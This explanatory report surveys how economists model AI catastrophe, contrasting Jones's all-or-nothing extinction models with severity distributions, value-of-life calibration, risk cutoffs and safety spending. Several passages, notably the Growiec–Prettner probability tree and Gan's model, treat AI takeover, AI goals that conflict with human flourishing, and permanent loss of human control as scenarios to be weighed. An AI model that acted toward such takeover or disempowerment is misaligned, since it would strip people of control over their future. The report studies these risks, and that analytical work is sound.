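# All-or-nothing extinction or a range of severities: how economists model AI catastrophe

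## What does it mean to model an AI catastrophe as all-or-nothing?

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people much richer, but could also cause a disaster. A small group of economists has built models to work out how much danger a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In these models, usually either everyone prospers or everyone dies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones set the pattern in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the main version of his model, adopting AI speeds up growth but has a single probability, δ, of killing every human being at once. This report calls models of this form extinction-only models.

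Economists who study pandemics, wars and depressions tend to work differently. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, let a catastrophe come in any size. One type kills a random share of the population, ψ, and leaves the survivors' living standards alone. The other type kills nobody and cuts everyone's consumption by a random share, φ. So where Jones needs to know only whether everyone dies, Martin and Pindyck need to know how many people die and how much the rest lose. It also matters whether the survivors ever get back what they lost. (Martin and Pindyck assume that they don't. Growth carries on after a consumption disaster, but from the lower level.)

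### The planner's problem

Both kinds of model start from a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's wellbeing and chooses on their behalf. Economists use the planner to work out what risk society ought to accept, which may be very different from the risk it ends up taking. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the real decision, and that these people seem unusually relaxed about the risk.

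The planner compares gambles by expected utility, where utility is a number for how well people live in a given future. The planner multiplies the utility of each possible future by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. In an extinction-only model, let δ be the probability of extinction and W be welfare in the future where AI goes well. If extinction counts as zero, adopting AI is worth (1 − δ) × W. The planner adopts AI if this is higher than welfare without it. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest δ at which the planner still adopts AI.

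Welfare builds up over many years, and the planner usually discounts later years, giving them less weight. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, wellbeing a century from now gets about 37 percent of the weight of wellbeing today; at 5 percent it gets less than 1 percent. Economists often use rates of 3 to 5 percent for money, but such rates give strange results when applied to people. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, gives the example of a 5 percent rate, which makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people now alive.

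The discount rate affects how much worse extinction is than other catastrophes. Leigh distinguishes the two with a survival term that multiplies each year's utility and equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 forever after extinction. An ordinary catastrophe temporarily lowers utility but leaves the survival term at 1. Suppose a disaster halves wellbeing for twenty years, after which life returns to normal, and that wellbeing would otherwise have stayed constant. At a 1 percent discount rate, the loss is about 9 percent of the loss from extinction. At 5 percent, it is about 32 percent, because the distant future that extinction also takes away counts for much less.

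### How fast money stops mattering

An extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The standard way to build this into a model is CRRA utility, short for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption per person, ū is a constant, and γ (risk aversion) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. Take γ = 2 and call today's consumption 1:

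- Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 units of utility.
- Going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.25.

The infinitely many doublings after that add another 0.25 in total, because utility has a ceiling, ū, whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling adds the same 0.69 and utility has no ceiling.

With γ = 2, Jones sets ū, the ceiling on utility, at 7, which puts the utility of an average American today at 6. Unlimited wealth would add one unit, while death would take away six. This is why Jones's planner becomes far more cautious about AI as γ rises from 1 to 2.

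Martin and Pindyck report that work in finance and macroeconomics puts γ between 2 and 5. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1. They warn that these models use the same parameter to describe how individuals like to spread their spending over time and to set how much risk of extinction humanity should run, although nobody has shown that the two are linked.

### Putting a price on risk of death

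The planner also needs a way to trade lives against consumption. Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people give up money for small reductions in their risk of dying. They estimate it mostly from people's actual choices, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000. This is more than a year of US GDP per person, roughly $85,000. The amount seems more reasonable given that it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty.

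The $10 million figure is round and probably low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which would raise the price of the same 1 percent risk to $142,000.

Jones also uses the VSL to calibrate utility to the real world. Spread over forty years, $10 million comes to about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average yearly consumption. This ratio is the 6 in the last example, and Jones picks ū so that the model reproduces it.

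There are good reasons to be uneasy about using the VSL this way. It is estimated from choices about small risks, and Martin and Pindyck expect that people would pay much more than it implies to avoid a high chance of death. They also note that the VSL of a country's whole population can easily exceed the value of everything the country will produce over the next forty years. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that applying the VSL to extinction assumes the loss of everybody is exactly the sum of the losses of each person separately. That may be true, but estimates from car safety and risky jobs can't show whether it is, because the people in those settings weren't making choices about human extinction.

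A more technical worry is that estimates of the VSL may conflict with the chosen value of γ. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023) cites estimates that a 10 percent rise in income raises the VSL by 5 to 10 percent. With γ = 2, Jones's formula makes it rise by more than 20 percent. To match the estimates, γ would have to lie between about 0.3 and 0.8, where utility has no upper limit and a gamble on enormous wealth looks much better. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge the same inconsistency but keep γ above 1, which the evidence from finance supports. The cautious results therefore depend on whether a modeller trusts that evidence or the VSL estimates.

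### Same average, different catastrophe

A severity distribution assigns a probability to each possible size of catastrophe. Asteroid strikes, for example, vary widely in severity. Chevalier cites yearly odds of roughly 1 in 20,000 for a strike that causes mass casualties in one area and 1 in 700,000 for one that might bring down civilization. A model that included only the second kind would leave out most of the strikes that kill people, though not necessarily most of the deaths.

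Now take two invented AI hazards.

| Share of people killed | All-or-nothing hazard | Spread-out hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0 | 1% |
| 5% | 0 | 10% |
| Nobody | 99% | 88.8% |
| **Mean share killed** | **1%** | **1%** |

The first hazard is all-or-nothing, with a probability of extinction δ = 1 percent and no chance of a lesser catastrophe. The second has δ = 0.2 percent, plus a probability q = 11 percent of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Both have the same mean, the average over all outcomes weighted by probability, which is 80 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. But the tail, the probability of the very largest outcomes, is five times heavier in the all-or-nothing case. (A fat tail is one in which extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average.)

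A hazard that is certain to kill 1 percent of the population and one with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone give each person the same chance of dying. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, avoiding either is worth $100,000 per person. Jones's 2023 model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, for the same reason. Jones grants that many people feel the two should not be equivalent, and that taking this feeling seriously could mean tolerating less extinction risk.

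Someone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because of all the people who would never be born, will much prefer the spread-out hazard. But someone who worries about how mass death affects survivors, including their hospitals and food supplies, may well prefer the all-or-nothing hazard, because some catastrophe is about eleven times as likely under the spread-out one.

Models with a range of severities can still exclude extinction. Martin and Pindyck base one of their scenarios on the pandemics of the past century: on average, one arrives every fifty years and kills about 4 percent of the population. This gives a 14 percent chance, within twenty years, of a pandemic that kills at least 4 percent, and a 5 percent chance of one that kills at least 8 percent. Under the same formula, the chance of a pandemic that kills at least half the population is about 1 in 40 million,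 and the chance of one that kills everyone is exactly zero. That is reasonable for influenza, but applying a ready-made severity model like this one to AI would leave out the only catastrophe that extinction-only models include.

### Why modellers choose two outcomes

Economists model AI catastrophe as all-or-nothing largely because it is convenient. Lashkari fits Jones's whole framework into a single line with two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and praises the analysis as "simple and transparent". The reader can see which assumption drives which result. In the simplest version, population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gains and losses equally.

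The binary form also needs only one probability, while a severity distribution needs one for every size of disaster. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner call calibrating even this single probability "a daunting task" because there is no close historical analogy. A modeller could reasonably prefer to guess one number rather than several.

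Assuming that everyone dies also simplifies the model. The modeller doesn't have to work out how survivors live, how long they take to rebuild, or whether a smaller population is a loss in itself, and can simply set utility at death to zero. Jones calls this zero a free normalization, which is true as long as ū is large enough to make the utility of being alive positive.

Leigh's lecture gives a principled reason to model extinction separately from other disasters. Recessions end and countries rebuild after wars, but extinction is a different kind of event because it leaves no later generation to repair the damage. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the other disasters can be left out of the calculation. Whether they can depends on how likely they are and how much weight the distant future gets.

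The line between the two outcomes is also blurrier than a single δ suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count a catastrophe as existential if it kills everyone or permanently reduces the world's welfare to about zero, so a catastrophe can be existential even if people survive it. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer control their future, in their probability of doom. They also describe a world in which the AI running the economy stops working and people have to rebuild from some primitive level of technology. They say this may or may not threaten humanity's existence, so it doesn't fit naturally into a two-outcome model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a catastrophe's immediate severity from its effect on humanity's long-run potential, and notes that people could permanently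 lose meaningful control over their lives without any such catastrophe.

Counting outcomes short of extinction could raise or lower the risk worth tolerating, depending on what δ stands for in an extinction-only model. If δ covers only true extinction, smaller disasters add to the harm already counted, so AI looks worse and the planner should tolerate less risk. But a forecaster who says "1 percent" may have in mind something like the spread-out hazard in the table, where most of the expected deaths come from events that leave most people alive. A modeller who enters that 1 percent as δ overstates the chance of extinction fivefold, and correcting the mistake could make AI look better.

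## How do extinction-only models decide how much risk is worth taking?

Jones builds two models. In one, the planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI, and in the other, the planner decides whether to switch it on.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI is running, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. (Here δ is a yearly risk; in Jones's second model it is the usual one-off risk.) After T years, people consume c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today, and the chance that they are still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all of this happens at once. The planner picks T, everyone either dies immediately or survives, and the survivors' consumption stays at its new level forever. The planner therefore chooses T to maximize

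e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI for another year costs a probability δ of losing everything life is worth, or δ × u(c). In return, consumption grows by g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the cost has risen to equal the benefit:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American today, it is about 6. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth (g) at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction (δ), so g/δ is 10. The planner then runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

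How long this takes depends on γ. With log utility (γ = 1), v(c) rises from 6 to 10 when the logarithm of consumption rises by 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher than today. The planner then switches the AI off after four and a half years, at a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, at a 2 percent risk.

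If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. An increase of one percentage point therefore moves the planner from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none, and Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

The answer also depends on whose consumption goes into the formula. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. This person would accept the 2 percent yearly risk that the average American refuses. Jones's numbers are for Americans, and a planner for the whole world would presumably accept more risk.

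In this model, growth stops when the AI stops running. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, instead lets the economy keep growing at 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. In the case that changes most, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause for safety research that lowers the yearly risk by 5 or 10 percent of its original level. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the planner is patient or the reduction is 10 percent. Otherwise, the delay to growth lowers welfare by more than the added safety raises it.

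### A one-time gamble

Jones's second model produces the risk cutoff, δ*. AI now permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and the whole risk δ falls at the moment of adoption. With U for total discounted welfare, setting (1 − δ) × U(AI) equal to U(no AI) gives the cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

With γ = 2 the sum is short enough to do by hand. Utility in any year is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and assumes that 1 percent of people die each year of ordinary causes, so the effective discount rate is 2 percent. A utility of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. From this the planner subtracts the 1/c part, which shrinks as people get richer:

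- Without AI, it comes to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so welfare is 325.
- With AI, it comes to 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately. The 1/c term then disappears and welfare is 350, but the cutoff rises only to 7.1 percent because utility has a ceiling. The future without AI already provides 93 percent of the welfare that any amount of money could provide, so the planner will accept only a small risk of losing it to gain the remaining 7 percent. With γ at or below 1, utility has no ceiling, and the planner will accept any risk short of certain extinction to get infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and counts it in favor of values of γ above 1.

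The table gives the cutoffs for each case, including ones where AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than infinite wealth, because wealth can only raise yearly utility toward its ceiling, while extra years add utility even for people already at the ceiling. In the γ = 2 example, halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5 percent, which raises the maximum value of the future from 350 to 467.

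Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the discount rate until the effective rate is close to zero. For a singularity with γ = 2 and no change in mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. Part of this rise comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean more people. But even with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones still finds that a planner would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

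Bostrom (2026) takes the same reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only people alive now and supposes that AI could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400, so the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. This assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3 percent annually, with the same death rates, would lower the cutoff to about 44 percent. When Bostrom includes the option to wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous, the best delay is usually a few years.

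Results like these depend on treating a lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction as the same kind of benefit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the two risks differ because people can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but nothing insures against the death of everyone. If they are right, the large cutoffs in the columns with halved mortality overstate how much extinction risk medical gains can justify.

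Jones's comparison also assumes that a world without AI has no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress may reduce the total risk by producing technical solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. If the world without AI had a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and AI would remove that risk, Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 to about 9.6 percent.

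If an AI disaster killed a tenth of the population and rapid growth followed, Jones's model could represent the outcome only as a complete success or as extinction, and both would be badly wrong.

### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever the planner does, and asks how much to spend on making it safer. There is a one-time risk of extinction, δ, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending x on safety lowers δ but leaves less for consumption. The planner keeps spending until the last dollar gives up as much utility as it protects:

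u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility of a dollar of consumption today. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the last dollar reduces the risk, V is the value of the rest of a person's life if everyone survives, and β discounts it to the present. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life / yearly consumption)

where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in safety spending. Jones starts with deliberately low guesses: 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ. The last term is about 180, which is a $10 million life divided by US consumption of $56,000 per person. Multiplying the three together suggests spending 1.8 percent of GDP.

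The full model gives a much higher figure. In its baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also runs the model 10 million times with random inputs, including an extinction risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs, though it is zero in a third of them. These results put no weight on future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises optimal spending in the baseline to 29.5 percent of GDP.

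The baseline figure fails a simple check, however, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to count the benefits of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one year. With all ten years of costs included, the first dollar of spending would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero.

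Spending on AI safety can still be justified, but only with a higher risk, more effective research or some concern for future generations. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, it becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4 percent, which is lower than the median estimates of 5 and 10 percent in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

Jones's motivating example is Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP. Much of the pandemic's cost fell on survivors who lost income. Jones's model includes the risk of death but not survivors' losses, so economists can't use it to calculate how much to spend on avoiding an AI disaster that is mainly economic.

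### Extinction that comes later

Jones's catastrophes happen at a single moment. Growiec and Prettner allow for an AI that seems safe at first and kills everyone decades later. They describe the future as a tree with four branching points:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
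- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that its goals start out well but go wrong later, and nobody can correct them.

The overall probability of doom is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is 50 percent, this comes to about 19 percent. The tree also has three good endings. AI may never become transformative, it may speed up growth while people stay in charge, or a well-behaved AI may take over and produce enormous wealth, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia".

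The preferred case has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year after an AI takeover, compared with 1.75 percent without one. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner adopts AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left. These two limits are closely related because, at this discount rate, everything after 196 years has only 0.28 percent of the total weight. With log utility, the planner accepts a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 42 years.

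They also consider a risk that increases as the economy grows. If the yearly chance of extinction rises in line with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ = 1.5 practically never adopts AI.

The 0.28 percent cutoff is far lower than anything in Jones's table, even though γ is below 2. Most of the gap comes from how the two models value being alive. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, where people are no better off than dead. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, roughly as if a person could survive on a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing this with Jones's value of six, and changing nothing else in their model, would raise the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

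Growiec and Prettner's estimates of willingness to pay (WTP) are less sensitive to this choice because they use log utility. WTP here is the share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to turn a risky AI into a safe one. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people would give up about 70 percent or more at every growth rate and discount rate tested, and 87.5 percent with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. Valuing a year of life as Jones does would lower the 87.5 percent figure only to about 80 percent.

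People in this model could give up seven-eighths of all consumption and be back at today's living standards in about seven years, because the economy grows by 30 percent a year. The result is a poor guide to what people would pay if AI brought more ordinary growth, or if they had to pay before the growth arrived. Seven-eighths is also the most they would pay to remove the risk completely, which is different from the best amount to spend on research that might not work.

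Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom, and their welfare calculations give every kind of doom a value of zero, as if everyone had died. If life under an AI that nobody can overrule would still be worth living, this overstates the loss from doom. Suppose disempowerment makes up half of p(doom) and is half as good as cornucopia. The average loss from doom is then 75 percent rather than 100 percent, and the planner could accept a p(doom) of 0.37 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

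Some omissions have the opposite effect. The tree covers only AI takeovers, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total risk. They also warn that even a well-intentioned AI could leave large parts of the population worse off. Both could cause serious harm without ending humanity, and the welfare calculations include neither.

### Newer models keep the single disaster

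Several papers from 2026 model what determines the probability of catastrophe instead of taking it as given. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building more capable AI. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1 percent, but to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. Gan takes the starting point from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

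Without any safety research, the final AI system in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Meeting the cap requires halving the danger nearly six times. If all of the company's computing power goes to safety, each halving takes about three months, so the work fits into the 30 months available. But nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline. Under Gan's proposed policy, the company does the safety research first and then develops AI at the original pace. Even if research is only just productive enough for this to work, the risk falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

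Gan deliberately doesn't put the risk and the cost into the same units, so the model can't be used to judge whether 8 percent is low enough. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would refuse an 8 percent risk even for infinite wealth, unless AI also made people live longer. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control, so a serious accident from which people regained control would not count toward the cap.

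Companies may choose a different level of risk than a planner would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race ahead or slow down while safety research catches up. If AI gets too far ahead of safety, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They race when the danger is low, but once it is high enough, each has a selfish reason to slow down. Slowing down is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress from each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology.

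In Fudenberg and Koh's all-or-nothing model, firms hold back because a disaster would cost them everything. If it cost each firm a tenth of its profits and most of the damage fell on other people, they would have much less reason to slow down.

Extinction risk can also affect share prices. *Hedging the Singularity*, a 2026 paper on asset prices, treats AI stocks as insurance because they do well in a future where AI makes other sources of income less valuable. Investors therefore pay extra for them. With a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI stocks sell for about 15.5 times their dividends and other stocks for about 11. Extinction risk narrows this gap because nobody would be alive to benefit from the shares. A disaster with survivors could widen the gap if AI companies kept their profits while most people lost their income, since investors would have even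 more reason to want the insurance.

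## Does counting smaller catastrophes raise or lower the risk worth taking?

Jones's model has no place for a disaster with survivors, but adding one takes only a few lines of algebra. Once it is there, the planner tolerates a lower risk of extinction and a higher risk of catastrophe overall. Whether this means accepting more AI risk or less depends on which of the two someone has in mind. (Calculations below without a named source are illustrations that extend Jones's model, not published results.)

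### A ceiling on expected loss

Let W be welfare if AI goes well. In Jones's model, W is proportional to the number of people alive when AI arrives. Suppose a catastrophe kills a share ψ of them, the survivors live as well as they would have anyway, and the population never catches up. Welfare is then (1 − ψ) × W. If such a catastrophe has probability q and kills a share E[ψ] on average, and extinction has probability δ and leaves nothing, adopting AI is worth

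(1 − δ − q) × W + q × (1 − E[ψ]) × W = (1 − δ − q × E[ψ]) × W

The cutoff δ* is the point where (1 − δ*) × W equals welfare without AI, so the planner adopts AI if

δ + q × E[ψ] < δ*

The left side is the expected loss, the average share of welfare destroyed, with extinction counted as a loss of 1. So δ*, which Jones derived as a limit on the probability of extinction, is a limit on expected loss. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the limit is 4.9 percent. A 4.9 percent chance that everyone dies would reach that limit, and so would a 49 percent chance that a tenth of the population dies.

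A catastrophe can kill at most everyone, so E[ψ] is at most 1. At the limit, δ is therefore at most δ*, and the total probability of catastrophe, δ + q, is at least δ*. The spread-out hazard in the earlier table has a 0.2 percent chance of extinction and an 11 percent chance of something smaller. Its expected loss is 1 percent, so the planner would still accept it if every probability were almost 4.9 times as high. The chance of extinction would then be about 1 percent, and the chance of a mass-casualty disaster with survivors would be about 54 percent.

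### Substitution and addition

People who say that economists should count smaller catastrophes may be proposing either of two changes.

One way to count smaller catastrophes is by substitution, which moves part of the probability from extinction to something less severe. A modeller would do this after using δ for every serious catastrophe and then learning that most of them would leave survivors. Suppose one catastrophe in ten would kill everyone and the rest would each kill a sixth of the population. The mean share killed is then 25 percent, and the planner can tolerate a catastrophe probability of 4.9/0.25, or 19.6 percent, of which about 2 percentage points are extinction.

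The other is addition, in which the modeller keeps the extinction estimate and adds disasters the model had ignored. A 10 percent chance of losing 20 percent of the population is an expected loss of 2 percent, so including it cuts the tolerated extinction risk from 4.9 to 2.9 percent.

Substitution divides the cutoff and addition subtracts from it, so the effect of each depends on how cautious the planner was to begin with. The table applies the same two examples to Jones's cutoffs for 10 percent growth.

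| γ | Extinction-only cutoff | Tolerated catastrophe probability after substitution | Tolerated extinction risk after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | No limit | 33.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 19.6% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7.6% | Rejects AI |

With γ = 3, the added disasters alone exceed the limit, so the planner rejects AI even if extinction is impossible. With γ = 1.01, the planner would adopt AI even if it were certain to kill a quarter of humanity. So would a planner with γ = 2 if AI also halved the death rate, since the cutoff is then 29 percent. Few people would agree to the certain death of a quarter of humanity, but accepting a 29 percent chance that everyone dies is at least as strange, because it gives each person a worse chance of survival.

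The cutoff in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case is 0.28 percent, which leaves almost no room to add smaller catastrophes. A 3 percent chance of losing a tenth of the population, an expected loss of 0.3 percent, would be enough to rule out AI. Their p(doom) arguably needs adjusting in both directions, because it includes disempowerment, which may be less severe than extinction, but leaves out accidents and misuse.

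The two changes can easily cancel out. Suppose a modeller starts with δ = 5 percent, just above the cutoff for γ = 2, so the planner rejects AI. The modeller then finds that only 1 percentage point of this is extinction, and the other 4 are disasters that would kill a quarter of the population. The expected loss falls to 2 percent. Adding a 10 percent chance of an accident that kills 20 percent of people raises the expected loss to 4 percent, which is still below the cutoff, so the planner adopts AI. But if the accident would kill 30 percent, the expected loss is back at 5 percent and the planner rejects AI.

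Severity also matters for the 8 percent risk of losing control of AI that remains under Gan's policy. If life under an uncontrolled AI kept half its value, the expected loss would be 4 percent, which Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept in exchange for 10 percent growth.

### A tenth of the people, or a 10 percent chance of everyone

Jones's planner treats the death of a tenth of the population like a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. If m is the ordinary yearly death rate, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters.

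The shape of the severity distribution makes no difference to the expected-loss rule, because welfare falls linearly as ψ rises and so average welfare depends only on the average of ψ. Losing 4 percent of people for certain, a 40 percent chance of losing a tenth and a 4 percent chance of losing everyone all count the same, since the expected loss in each case is 4 percent. Jones's planner is risk-averse about consumption but risk-neutral about the number of people alive.

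An individual and a planner have different reasons for treating the two risks alike, and only the individual's reason still holds if the population later recovers. A person cares about their own chance of dying, which is 10 percent with or without a recovery. The planner adds up everyone's welfare over time, so losing a tenth of the population reduces total welfare by a full tenth only if the population stays smaller forever.

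Jones grants that many people don't see the two risks as equivalent. If extinction were twice as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths, the rule would become 2δ + q × E[ψ] < δ*. The tolerated extinction risk would fall from 4.9 to about 2.4 percent, or to about 1.4 percent if smaller catastrophes are counted as above.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner give one reason for the asymmetry, which is that births can make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction. Let m be the yearly chance of ordinary death and M the yearly chance of extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M, while someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, discounts it at M alone. In genetic terms, births make up for only part of the loss from ordinary deaths, because a child carries about half of a parent's genes.

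That argument works better for ordinary deaths than for a catastrophe. Births replace the people who die in a normal year, but a disaster that kills a fifth of the population also leaves fewer parents. The population returns to its old path only if the survivors have more children or die at a lower rate than they otherwise would have.

Government spending doesn't suggest that extinction counts for more than the deaths it causes. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most about $3 billion on asteroid defense to cut the ten-year risk of losing its entire population by about 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million. Chevalier suggests that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that the public struggles to judge very small probabilities. The second explanation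 seems more likely to me.

Chevalier's calculation also treats a strike on one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Excluding those strikes, which would each kill only a small share of the population, raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million, which is still only a sixth of the benchmark.

A planner could also reject expected utility. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* defends decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In a simple version, the planner squares the probability of avoiding the worst outcome. A 4 percent chance of extinction then counts as a loss of 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, which is above the 4.9 percent limit. A certain loss of 4 percent of people still counts as 4 percent, so the planner would accept it. However, the paper argues that such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. That makes sense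 only if some possible futures are worse than extinction, and Jones's model includes none.

### The same rule applied to spending

Jones's shortcut for safety spending, s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × risk × 180, already depends on treating the risks of extinction and smaller catastrophes alike, because Jones models extinction in the same way as deaths from Covid-19. The risk in the formula can therefore be expected mortality, δ + q × E[ψ].

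Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and a modeller adds a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth of the population. Expected mortality doubles from 1 to 2 percent, and the formula's ratio of safety spending to consumption doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 percent. As a share of income, spending rises from 1.8 to 3.5 percent. Spending falls if the modeller instead replaces extinction with a smaller catastrophe. If the original 1 percent is the chance of a catastrophe that kills a quarter of people on average, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 0.45 percent.

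In Jones's full model, doubling the initial risk from 1 to 2 percent raises spending by less than half, from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP. Each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before and takes away consumption that people value more. The accounting problem described earlier affects both figures, so the comparison between them is more useful than either figure alone.

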